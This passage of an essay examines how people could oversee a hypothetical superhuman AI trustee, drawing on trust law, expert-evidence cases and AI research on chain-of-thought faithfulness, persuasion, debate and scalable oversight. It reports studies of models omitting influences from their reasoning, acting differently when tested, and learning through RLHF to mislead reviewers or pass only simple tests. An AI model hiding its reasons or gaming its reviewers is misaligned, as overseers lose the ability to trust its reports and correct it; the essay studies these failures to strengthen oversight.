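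Spot checks work for facts that left a trace elsewhere, like a payment or a phone call. They can't verify an entry stating that the trustee bought the plant because of its forecast, since no bank or appraiser can confirm a motive.

### Whether an AI's explanation is the real reason

An AI trustee could keep a much fuller record than any committee. The operator's computers could save every document the system read, every calculation it ran, every message it sent, and the exact version of the model in use. The operator could also compute a "hash" of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and deposit it with an outsider. A matching hash would show that nobody had altered the log since the hash was computed, though the log could have been false when it was made. The computers that run the system should therefore produce the log automatically, so the reviewer doesn't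 have to rely on the system's own account of what it did.

The log would also contain the system's chain of thought, the thinking that a reasoning model writes out before it gives an answer. This text may leave out or misstate what affected the answer, even though it looks like the minutes of a meeting. The model produces both the text and the answer through billions of numerical operations.

Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that favours a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model mentions the hint in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran such tests in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent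 of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

More recent figures are higher but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent.

*Lie to Me* finds that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8 percent of the time, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found for a model of the same name. Much of the difference must come from the tests, so these results don't show that models are becoming more candid. The rates also depend on how the explanations are graded. The main figures in *Lie to Me* come from a Claude Sonnet model that judged whether each explanation acknowledged the hint. A second grading method raised the average to 82.6 percent, and raised the rate for one small model from 56.9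 to 80.2 percent. To learn how far to trust her own trustee's explanations, a reviewer would have to test that system on decisions like the ones under review.

Researchers also disagree about what these experiments measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning "can be faithful without hint verbalization", meaning that an explanation can be accurate even if it never mentions the hint. In its experiments, the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion about the answer. An explanation might leave out the professor but give the true steps by which the model then reached its answer, much as a committee's minutes may omit the newspaper article that first drew its attention to a company. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. The experiments used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model),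 so the results may not apply to the largest systems. Even if the steps in an explanation are true, it isn't good enough for reviewing a trustee if it leaves out a conflict of interest.

A more capable system might also do more of its thinking without writing it down, so a reviewer can't assume that written reasoning will become more informative as AI improves.

Written reasoning is still useful when it contains an admission. If the trustee wrote in its log that it had favoured the energy plant because the operator wanted cheap electricity, the reviewer would have strong evidence of disloyalty. She would learn less from a log that didn't mention the operator's interest. Suppose she initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that this interest had influenced the purchase. If the trustee discloses such influences 70 percent of the time, the omission should lower her estimate to about 7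 percent. If it discloses them only 25 percent of the time, the omission should lower it only to about 16 percent. A trustee with a reason to hide the influence might disclose it even less often than the experiments suggest.

The reviewer could also run an experiment. She could give the same version of the system the information it had in year 5, but with every reference to the operator's electricity contracts removed, and repeat this 100 times. If the system usually put 5 percent of the fund into the plant without those references and 30 percent with them, the contracts influenced the purchase, even if the system's explanation omits or denies this. She wouldn't need to understand the forecast to find this out. The method could also help in a case like *Dawson-Damer*, in which the court had to decide what the trustee would have done with better information. With an AI trustee, a reviewer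 could add the missing facts and run the system again to see what it does.

No court can run this experiment on a human trustee, who may also write down respectable reasons for a choice he made on other grounds. But the experiment works only if the operator has kept the old version of the system and everything it read, and it tests only the influences that the reviewer thinks to remove. A very capable system might also recognise that it was being tested and change its behaviour, in which case the results would show only how it acts under review.

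### Whether having to explain makes experts worse

A duty to explain decisions can also make the decisions worse. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that experts often act on reasons that only other experts can appreciate. If the public demands an explanation, an expert must either act on her real reasons and invent simpler ones for the public, which is deceptive, or do only what she can justify to non-experts, which wastes part of her expertise.

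Suppose an experienced investor turns down a company because its managers answered her questions slightly too smoothly. She may be right, but "too smooth" will look weak in the minutes. She could write that the price was too high, which wasn't her reason, or buy the shares because she can't defend refusing them. Prat described a different problem, in which a manager does what clients expect because they can see her trades. Nguyen's expert has to give reasons her clients can understand, even if they have no expectations.

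The usual reply is that experts can also be lazy, biased or corrupt, and secrecy helps them get away with it. Nguyen accepts that transparency can expose such conduct, and sees a trade-off between guarding against bad experts and letting good ones use their skill. Experts could soften this trade-off by explaining themselves to other experts, as surgeons do when they review each other's cases. Another investor might know exactly what "too smooth" means and whether the refusal was reasonable.

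A superhuman trustee would have no human colleagues to explain itself to. If no human could understand its real reasons, it would face Nguyen's choice in nearly every important decision. Training could make this worse if the operator rewarded the system whenever reviewers accepted its explanations, because the system would learn to give ones they would accept, whether or not they were true.

How much the residents lose by demanding explanations also depends on the decision. They could do without explanations for the small trades on which they would defer to the trustee anyway. For purchases as large as the energy plant, they could reasonably refuse any that the trustee could not justify in terms their experts could check. They would miss some excellent investments, but their experts would have a chance to catch a ruinous one before the money was spent.

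## Judging the reasoning without redoing the work

Even with a complete and truthful record, a reviewer must decide whether the reasons in it are good. She could not have produced those reasons herself, so she needs tests that take less skill than making the decision did. In June 2026 the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, applied such tests to a pension committee that had relied on professional advice.

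### Understanding the advice

In *In re Quest Diagnostics ERISA Litigation* (Bibas, 2026), employees of Quest, a medical laboratory company, argued that the committee that chose the menu of investments for their 401(k) retirement plan should have dropped two of them when they performed badly. The committee had help from outside consultants, mainly the firm Mercer.

One was the Fidelity Freedom Funds, a family of target-date funds. A target-date fund moves savers' money from shares into safer assets as they approach retirement, on a schedule called a glide path. In 2014 Fidelity changed the glide path so that the funds held more shares. The employees pointed out that the funds had ranked in the bottom half of their class for a year from mid-2013. The funds were the plan's default, so they received the money of anyone who didn't choose an investment. The other investment was the Invesco Global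 Real Estate Fund, which the employees said had lagged behind similar funds.

The trial judge had ruled for Quest without holding a trial. On appeal, Judge Bibas explained that the employees would lose if the committee's process was prudent, and that only an imprudent process would raise the further question of whether a prudent investor would have decided the same anyway. He drew three questions about the process from *Unisys*, the court's 1996 decision about another company's savings plan:

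1. Did the fiduciaries examine their advisers' data and ask for more where they needed it?
2. Did they work out and understand what the advisers' opinions rested on?
3. Was their process otherwise reasonable in the circumstances?

The committee met every quarter and had training every year. In its reports from 2014 to 2016, Mercer raised concerns about the funds Fidelity had put inside the Freedom Funds, but found no strong evidence for replacing them. In 2016 the committee commissioned a comparison with other target-date funds. It also met Fidelity, considered cheaper index funds, and asked Mercer to review the alternatives again in 2019. It put the Invesco fund on a watch list in 2017, met Invesco's representatives, and considered other property funds. The committee kept the fund because it offered some protection when markets fell.

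The employees' evidence against the committee included an email in which a Fidelity representative wrote that it "does not typically review my materials". Two committee members, questioned under oath, also could not remember the details of Mercer's method. The court called the email "a bad fact for Quest", but too slight to justify a trial. It attributed the members' lapses to ordinary forgetting after six to eight years, and asked what the committee as a whole had understood at the time. The employees' expert witness argued that the committee had to remove funds after a short period of poor returns. The court held that this was wrong in law, noted that the expert never answered the committee's main reason for keeping the Invesco fund, and ruled for Quest on every claim.

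The court treated professional advice as strong evidence of prudence but not as a complete defence, and said that following Mercer blindly might have been a breach. The committee had to understand the reasons for Mercer's recommendations.

However, the committee did not need a deep understanding. A fund invested heavily in shares is dangerous for people who withdraw all their savings at 65, because a crash just before then would leave them no time to recover. Quest's employees tended to leave their money in the plan after retiring, so their risk was smaller. A committee member could follow that argument and check the withdrawals in the plan's records without being able to build Mercer's financial models. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Third Circuit Holds That 401(k) Fiduciaries' Good Process Defeats Claims of Imprudence* (2026), advises committees that they don't have to become experts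 but should be able to discuss the main issues.

The residents in the invented case could appoint a human board to oversee the AI trustee, and the board would be in much the same position as Quest's committee. It could look for the facts the energy investment depended on, check them, and make sure it could follow the argument from them to the purchase. If the trustee explained that a nearby port would need a lot of electricity at night from year 9, the board could ask the port. But if the forecast depended on thousands of faint patterns in the data, with no small set of facts behind it, the board could not understand the basis of the advice. Under *Unisys* it would have to refuse the investment, even if it was excellent.

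*Quest* also shows how easily a court can be satisfied that people understood something, since much of the evidence was that Mercer had explained its reasons in a presentation. An AI trustee could give the board a clear presentation every week, so the residents should want better evidence. For instance, an outsider could ask each board member to say, without notes, what would have to happen for the investment to fail.

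### Relevant considerations and sound methods

English courts ask whether a trustee considered what it should have. After a road accident left Derek Pitt with severe head injuries, his wife, who managed his affairs, put his compensation into a trust. Her advisers overlooked inheritance tax, which a slightly different trust would have avoided. In *Pitt v Holt* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that courts can set aside a decision if the trustee breached its duty by ignoring something relevant. But trustees who follow apparently competent professional advice do not breach that duty if the advice turns out to be wrong. The court let Mrs Pitt undo the trust on the separate ground that she had made a serious mistake.

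A layperson can apply part of this test by listing the matters that any trustee should consider (tax, the beneficiaries' needs, the chance of losing everything) and looking for each in the record. She will find it harder to judge whether the trustee gave each matter the right weight. An AI trustee could pass this test just by mentioning every possible consideration. The rule on advice would also be too lenient on a human board that relied on a superhuman system, because the system would nearly always appear competent.

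American judges examine an expert witness's methods when they decide whether a jury may hear the testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed the anti-nausea drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. More than 30 published studies had found no link, and the families' experts relied on animal experiments, chemical comparisons and a new analysis of the published data. The US Supreme Court told judges to assess an expert's method rather than the conclusion, and to consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it. Chief Justice Rehnquist agreed that judges should keep out some testimony, but worried that the Court was asking them to become "amateur scientists".

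The Court soon found that it could not separate method from conclusion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals that had contaminated the fluid in the transformers he worked on. Some of his experts' evidence came from baby mice that developed tumours after being injected with huge doses, whereas he was an adult with much lower exposure and a different kind of cancer. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. English judges have a similar power under *Bolitho* to reject expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis.

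A reviewer could ask some of *Daubert*'s questions about an AI trustee. If the trustee had used its forecasting method to make 500 earlier predictions about construction costs, she could find out how often they were wrong. She would have more trouble with peer review and general acceptance, since the trustee has no human peers.

*Joiner*'s test is less reliable when the expert is much abler than the reviewer. A chess beginner may mistake a grandmaster's sacrifice for a blunder because she can't see the ten moves that justify it. With a human expert, a judge can ask a second expert whether steps are missing or merely unstated. But a superhuman trustee might be the only one able to supply those steps, and there might be too many for anyone to read.

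### Choosing between experts

Alvin Goldman, a philosopher, considered a similar problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice hears two experts disagree and does not know enough to judge the question herself. Goldman identified five kinds of evidence that might help her, which work differently for each of the three competence gaps:

| Evidence | Expert with peers | Only expert in a field | Superhuman trustee |
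|---|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | A rival can expose mistakes | Experts in neighbouring fields can test parts | No human can answer the hardest arguments |
| Agreement among other experts | Useful if they judged independently | No other experts to ask | Only other AI systems can agree or disagree |
| Assessments of the expert, such as qualifications | Degrees, licences and references | General qualifications only | Ability tests, which humans may be unable to mark |
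| Interests and biases | Contracts and fees reveal many | Contracts and fees reveal many | The operator's interests are easier to find than the system's aims |
| Track record | Useful if there are enough results | Useful, but with nobody to compare | Useful for frequent decisions, weak for rare ones |

Goldman recognised that a novice can't assess many of an expert's arguments directly. The novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other changes the subject, which is some evidence about who knows more. But he warned that polish can make a skilled debater or a well-coached witness sound knowledgeable. A superhuman trustee would presumably be very polished, so its fluency would be poor evidence that it was right.

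Goldman also thought that agreement among experts misleads less often when they have thought for themselves. If a guru's followers repeat whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word. Agreement among 1,000 copies of the AI trustee would likewise add nothing to the word of one copy.

He put more hope in track records, because a layperson can often check a prediction that she could never have made. She may not understand how an astronomer calculated the date of the next eclipse, but she can look at the sky that day. The residents could test an AI trustee's short-term predictions the same way. They would also need to see the failed predictions, since a trustee that makes thousands can always find some impressive ones to show them.

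The law professor Scott Brewer was more pessimistic in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998). He doubted that judges and jurors without scientific training can choose between competing scientists for legitimate reasons. They don't know enough to second-guess the science, and ordinary logic seldom settles the dispute because both scientists can be coherent. A witness's confidence doesn't show that the testimony is right. Both scientists may have good qualifications, and it takes expertise to say whose are more relevant. Brewer concluded that a non-expert's choice is often arbitrary even when it happens to be correct, and that the losing party deserves a decision made for better reasons. He wanted the person with legal authority to have scientific training too.

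Brewer's argument is strongest when two equally respectable scientists disagree about something that only scientists can assess. It is weaker in a case like *Quest*, where the important argument was simple and rested on a fact about employees' withdrawals. A novice may also learn something decisive about an expert's interests, such as the operator's contract to buy cheap electricity from the plant.

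But Brewer's solution cannot be used for a superhuman trustee, because no human judge could train enough to match it. Giving another AI system the authority to judge would leave the residents with a second system whose reasoning they could not assess.

### Sorting claims by how people can check them

A reviewer can separate the trustee's reasoning into claims and sort them by how they could be checked, rather than accept or reject the reasoning as a whole. A computer can verify some claims completely, and people can investigate others by sampling or measurement. Neither method can check long-range forecasts or value judgments by the time the trustee has to decide.

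In the programming language Lean, an author can write out a mathematical proof so precisely that a program can confirm every step. A reader who trusts the program needs to understand only the statement being proved, not the proof itself. If an AI trustee could prove its decisions correct in this way, the competence gap would hardly matter.

OpenAI tried this on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems. An unreleased model had produced most of the work. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for about 42 percent of the main results.

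A day later the company withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits experts with spotting the sign error.

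Without a Lean proof, somebody has to read the manuscript. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether research-level proofs are correct without expert review. For an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. According to Fakti.bg, an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that the company published about half of the October results without full verification.

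Some of the October manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Checking the manuscripts could also take far longer than producing them. An average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, but if one mathematician needed a week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 14 years.

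A Lean proof can also mislead people who read only the accompanying text, because Lean checks the code and not the text. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, compares OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and finds that the paper claims a stronger estimate at one point than the code proves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

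A similar dispute followed in October, when OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists later released the Lean code with its own assessment. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic argues that OpenAI exaggerated what the code proves. The official description of the prize problem excludes this type of existence proof unless the author also establishes further properties of the theory, which the critic believes OpenAI had not done. Checking the steps of a proof does not settle whether it proves the right statement.

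An AI trustee could mislead the residents in the same way. It might prove that the fund would never lose more than 10 percent if electricity prices stayed within a certain range, then tell the residents that it had capped their losses at 10 percent. The summary would be false, even though the proof was valid, because it left out the condition on prices. To notice this, the residents would need someone to compare the summary with the exact statement of the theorem, which is much easier than checking the proof.

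Besides mathematics, computers can verify parts of a trustee's work, such as whether a portfolio stays within the limits in the trust deed or whether the trustee calculated a tax bill correctly from given figures. In some planning problems, a system can also supply a short calculation proving that no cheaper plan exists under the stated assumptions, though a computer can't prove that those assumptions are true.

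People can check some assumptions by sampling or measurement. A reviewer of the energy investment could ask an engineer to test a prototype, get a second quote for the turbines, or confirm that the operator owned the land. These checks help, but she should not assume that the remaining claims are as reliable as the ones she checked.

Suppose the case for the plant depends on 40 claims, of which she can check 30. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 33 percent. If she checks the 30 and finds them all true, that chance falls to 10 percent. Now suppose the 30 checkable claims are simple and each has only a 0.1 percent chance of being false, while the other ten are difficult and each has a 5 percent chance. The same checks would then reduce the chance of at least one false claim only from 42 percent to 40 percent, and she would learn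 almost nothing about whether the whole argument was sound.

The difficult claims are likely to include long-range forecasts, such as the price of electricity in 20 years, which nobody can check yet. A reviewer can check the data behind such a forecast and the method's record on shorter-range predictions, but the forecast may still be wrong because of an invention or a war that nothing in the data suggested.

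Value judgments are different because the trustee's superior ability does not entitle it to make them. The residents can decide for themselves how much risk to take and how to divide benefits between people alive now and those born later. A technical setting may hide such a choice. One example is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which forecasters reduce future money to compare it with present money. A benefit of $1 billion in 50 years is worth about $372 million today at a rate of 2 percent, but only $54 million at 6 percent. The choice of rate may depend partly on market interest rates and partly on a view about how much future residents matter. The trustee should state such choices separately and ask the residents to approve them.

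Most of a trustee's tasks, such as payments, tax returns and trades within fixed limits, may be easy to check, but most of the large decisions are not. The Quest committee could look up past returns and withdrawals, but it still had to predict how the Freedom Funds would perform and decide how much risk suited Quest's employees. The $3 billion energy investment likewise depends on a forecast and on the residents' willingness to put 30 percent of their fund into one plant. Proofs and spot checks could remove many mistakes from the argument without testing its most important parts, the forecast and the judgment about how much risk to accept.

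### How well people judge AI work

Experts can recognise poor AI work when they know the subject well enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

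The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few ways to detect a problem from inside a model, failed, and concluded that none existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". *Joiner* allows judges to reject reasoning with this kind of gap, and a careful layperson might have noticed it too.

AI reviewers raised many of the same faults. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues could not determine whether this system could tell good papers from bad or would have rejected anything, because both papers were bad. When a more lenient outside tool recommended acceptance, both agents mentioned it prominently in their final reports, and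 a trustee could do the same with a favourable opinion.

This study gives only limited support to human review of a superhuman trustee. It covered two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions, so they knew them thoroughly and had in effect already done the work that a reviewer of the energy investment could not do. Ordinary expert review is much less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a major AI conference sent the same papers to two committees. The results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

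People without that knowledge are easier to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it in writing with an AI or a human. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In another experiment, AI increased donations to a charity, relative to a neutral chat, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

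The listeners' sense of whether their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues think this volume explains much of the systems' advantage.

When the researchers limited an AI to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims per conversation and was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. A court or board could similarly limit an AI trustee's submissions and give reviewers time to check each claim. Reviewers would still need to check the claims because the AI could still persuade people under the limit.

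The participants also had no documents to examine and no duty to reach the right answer, as a reviewer would. They were volunteers in a conversation that lasted about 14 minutes. Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted them again 5 to 10 months later, but that wouldn't help a board that had already spent $3 billion on a purchase it approved on the day of a persuasive presentation.

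Training can unintentionally make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people approve of or that a model of human approval scores highly. Reviewers had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to two-choice questions about long passages. With one version of the training, their error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, worse than chance. The model was hardly more accurate, but people approved its answers more often. It had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers and to make them sound consistent.

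The researchers found a similar effect in programming. They rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because human reviewers tended to use simple tests. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones, and that were more difficult to read. Reviewers had ten minutes and could run the programs themselves, but their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent after this training.

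The models were small by current standards and the reviewers had little time, so the figures don't predict how often a court would go wrong. But the experiments do show that reviewers' approval becomes less informative when a developer uses it as a reward. The operator of an AI trustee should therefore not train the system on its reviewers' verdicts, and should keep some of their tests secret so that the system can't learn to pass them without doing the underlying work well.

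## Borrowing expertise from advisers, auditors and other AI systems

A reviewer who can't assess part of a trustee's reasoning can ask an expert who can. Trustees, company directors and judges all rely on experts, and American law sets out when each may do so.

### What the law requires of people who rely on experts

American trustees once had to choose investments themselves, under a rule stated in the Restatement of 1959 and quoted in the official comment in *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 15-1.1-109*. Section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act reversed that rule. Under the Rhode Island Legislature's *Delegation of investment and management functions*, a trustee may delegate whatever a prudent trustee with similar skills could, but must take care in selecting the agent, setting the terms of the job, and periodically reviewing the agent's work.

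Suppose a retired teacher is the trustee for her grandchildren and hires a fund manager. She needs to look into his background, tell him how much risk the children can afford, and read his reports, but she doesn't need to know how to pick shares. The Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2019) lists things to check, including the manager's experience, past performance, licences and insurance against mistakes. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Delegation of investment and management functions; duties; limitations*, she is not responsible for the manager's investment decisions if she chooses, instructs and monitors him carefully.

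Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute gives company directors similar protection. According to *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), directors must rely on the advice in good faith and believe it is within the expert's professional competence, and the company must have selected the expert with reasonable care. The Trans Union directors tried to use this defence in *Van Gorkom*, but the court rejected it because their chairman had not read the merger agreement and so could not give them a report worth relying on.

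*Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981) deals with advisers who may sympathise with the people under review. William Maldonado, a shareholder, sued ten of Zapata's officers and directors on the company's behalf. Quimbee's *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* explains that the whole board was among the defendants, so the company added two outside directors and made them a committee to investigate. The committee wanted the suit dismissed.

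The Delaware Supreme Court responded with a two-step test, which LexPlug's *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* summarises. The company must first prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. The judge may then use her own business judgment to decide whether dismissal would be best for the company. The court added this second step because directors may be lenient with fellow directors, knowing they could one day be defendants themselves.

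Committees can pass this test. In *Kaplan v. Wyatt* (1985), the Supreme Court of Delaware upheld a dismissal that a committee had requested. But judges look closely at independence. FindLaw describes a later case in which a Delaware judge refused to follow the recommendation of a committee at the software company Oracle. Both committee members were Stanford professors, and the defendants included another Stanford professor and major donors to the university.

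These rules share three conditions. First, the adviser must be competent. Second, the adviser must be independent. Even under section 9, a trustee who hired her brother-in-law without considering anyone else would struggle to show that she had chosen carefully. Third, the person who relies on the advice must stay engaged, as the committee in *Quest* did when it learned the reasons for its consultant's recommendations.

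### Who could advise the residents

The residents in the invented case could hire engineers and accountants, but those advisers could not assess the forecast behind the $3 billion purchase. Only another AI system could, and the residents would find that system as hard to assess as the trustee.

The Kansas list would not help much in choosing an AI adviser, because nobody licenses AI systems as investment advisers and a new system has little experience. Insurance might help a little, because an insurer that would have to pay for the adviser's mistakes has a reason to investigate the adviser. But the insurer's staff would face the same competence gap.

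The residents could instead use an older, weaker system that people had tested for years. They would have better grounds for trusting it, but it might not understand the forecast either. The residents could also have two very capable systems criticise each other, so that they don't need to trust either one.

### AI debate

In an AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides which is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who hoped that two equally capable systems would each do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they could, because an opponent could expose a lie.

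In a debate about the energy plant, the trustee might argue that the plant will be profitable, and the critic might reply that the forecast assumes a nearby port will buy electricity at night from year 9. If the trustee says the port has promised to do so, the critic can answer that the promise expires in year 8. A resident who could not have found this weakness among thousands of assumptions could then settle the point by reading one contract.

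This could work because finding a flaw is often easier than producing the work. A programmer may need a week to write a program, but a single input that crashes it proves it is faulty. Likewise, the critic needs to find only one serious mistake that the judge can confirm, and doesn't have to produce a better forecast.

However, failing to find a mistake doesn't show that there isn't one. Some arguments also have no single weak point. For example, a forecast might combine thousands of slightly optimistic guesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites research which found that larger models produce work that is harder to criticise, but are also better critics. It is unknown which effect will be stronger in a superhuman system.

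### What happens when the judge is weaker

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran one of the first large tests, in which weaker models judged debates between two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, then one of Google's best models. They used nine sets of two-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which one system argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy. The residents are also in that position if they hear only from the trustee.

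The judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When consultants could choose which answer to defend, they chose the wrong one on 12 to 29 percent of questions, depending on the type of task. The judges believed these consultants about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Debate made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers, but somewhat more likely to reject right ones.

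Debate looked less impressive when compared with a judge answering the question alone. It helped when the debaters could quote an article that the judge had not seen. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better without it. A human reviewer could close a gap in information by getting the trustee's records, but the gap in ability would remain, and the experiment gave less reason to think that debate could overcome it.

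Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight gets worse as this gap grows. They used Elo ratings, the system that chess organisations use to rank players. The weaker player's chance of winning is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

A player rated 400 points below her opponent should win one game in 11, or about 9 percent. Engels and colleagues rated AI models on general ability and, separately, on their skill as overseer or opponent in four games, including debate and a party game about spotting a hidden liar. They estimated that an overseer facing a system rated 400 points higher in general ability would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent of the time in the other three games.

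Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 percent of the time, so at this gap the judge would learn almost nothing from the debate. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were not noticeably harder to judge. But the models were only playing roles researchers had given them, and none was superhuman.

In newer experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points out of 100 under the main instructions. The score averages the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Most of the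 gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings that failed, judges checked much less themselves once a critic was involved, and treated its view as testimony. A director makes the same mistake when she relies blindly on a consultant. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so the residents might get most of the benefit from a single written critique. However, there were only five pairings, and a computer could mark every solution, which it can't do with an investment.

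In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also tested human judges. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When people questioned a single AI consultant instead, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, not a significant change.

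Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but people were still wrong 42 percent of the time on questions where guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time. That is not accurate enough for a $3 billion purchase. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

Weaker AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, but the fall could be chance. None of the methods for combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. On panels of similar AI judges, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than an incorrect minority corrected itself. The reverse was true on more varied panels.

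### When reviewers share a blind spot

Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different things. Suppose three AI reviewers examine the trustee's proposals, and each misses 20 percent of the serious flaws. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a particular serious flaw is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent.

Now suppose that 10 percent of flaws are invisible to all three, perhaps because the same false assumption appears throughout their training data. Each reviewer still misses 20 percent overall, so each must miss one in nine of the remaining flaws, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that all three miss a flaw is then:

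0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101, or 10.1 percent

| Number of reviewers | Flaws all of them miss, if misses are independent | Flaws all of them miss, if 10 percent are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Each reviewer does equally well when tested alone, with or without the shared blind spot, so the residents would notice it only if they compared the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose 30 percent of proposals have a serious flaw, and the reviewers never raise false alarms. If all three reviewers approve a proposal, the chance that it is flawed is 0.3 percent if their misses are independent, but 4.2 percent if they share the blind spot. Residents who assumed independence would be taking about 12 times the risk they thought they were.

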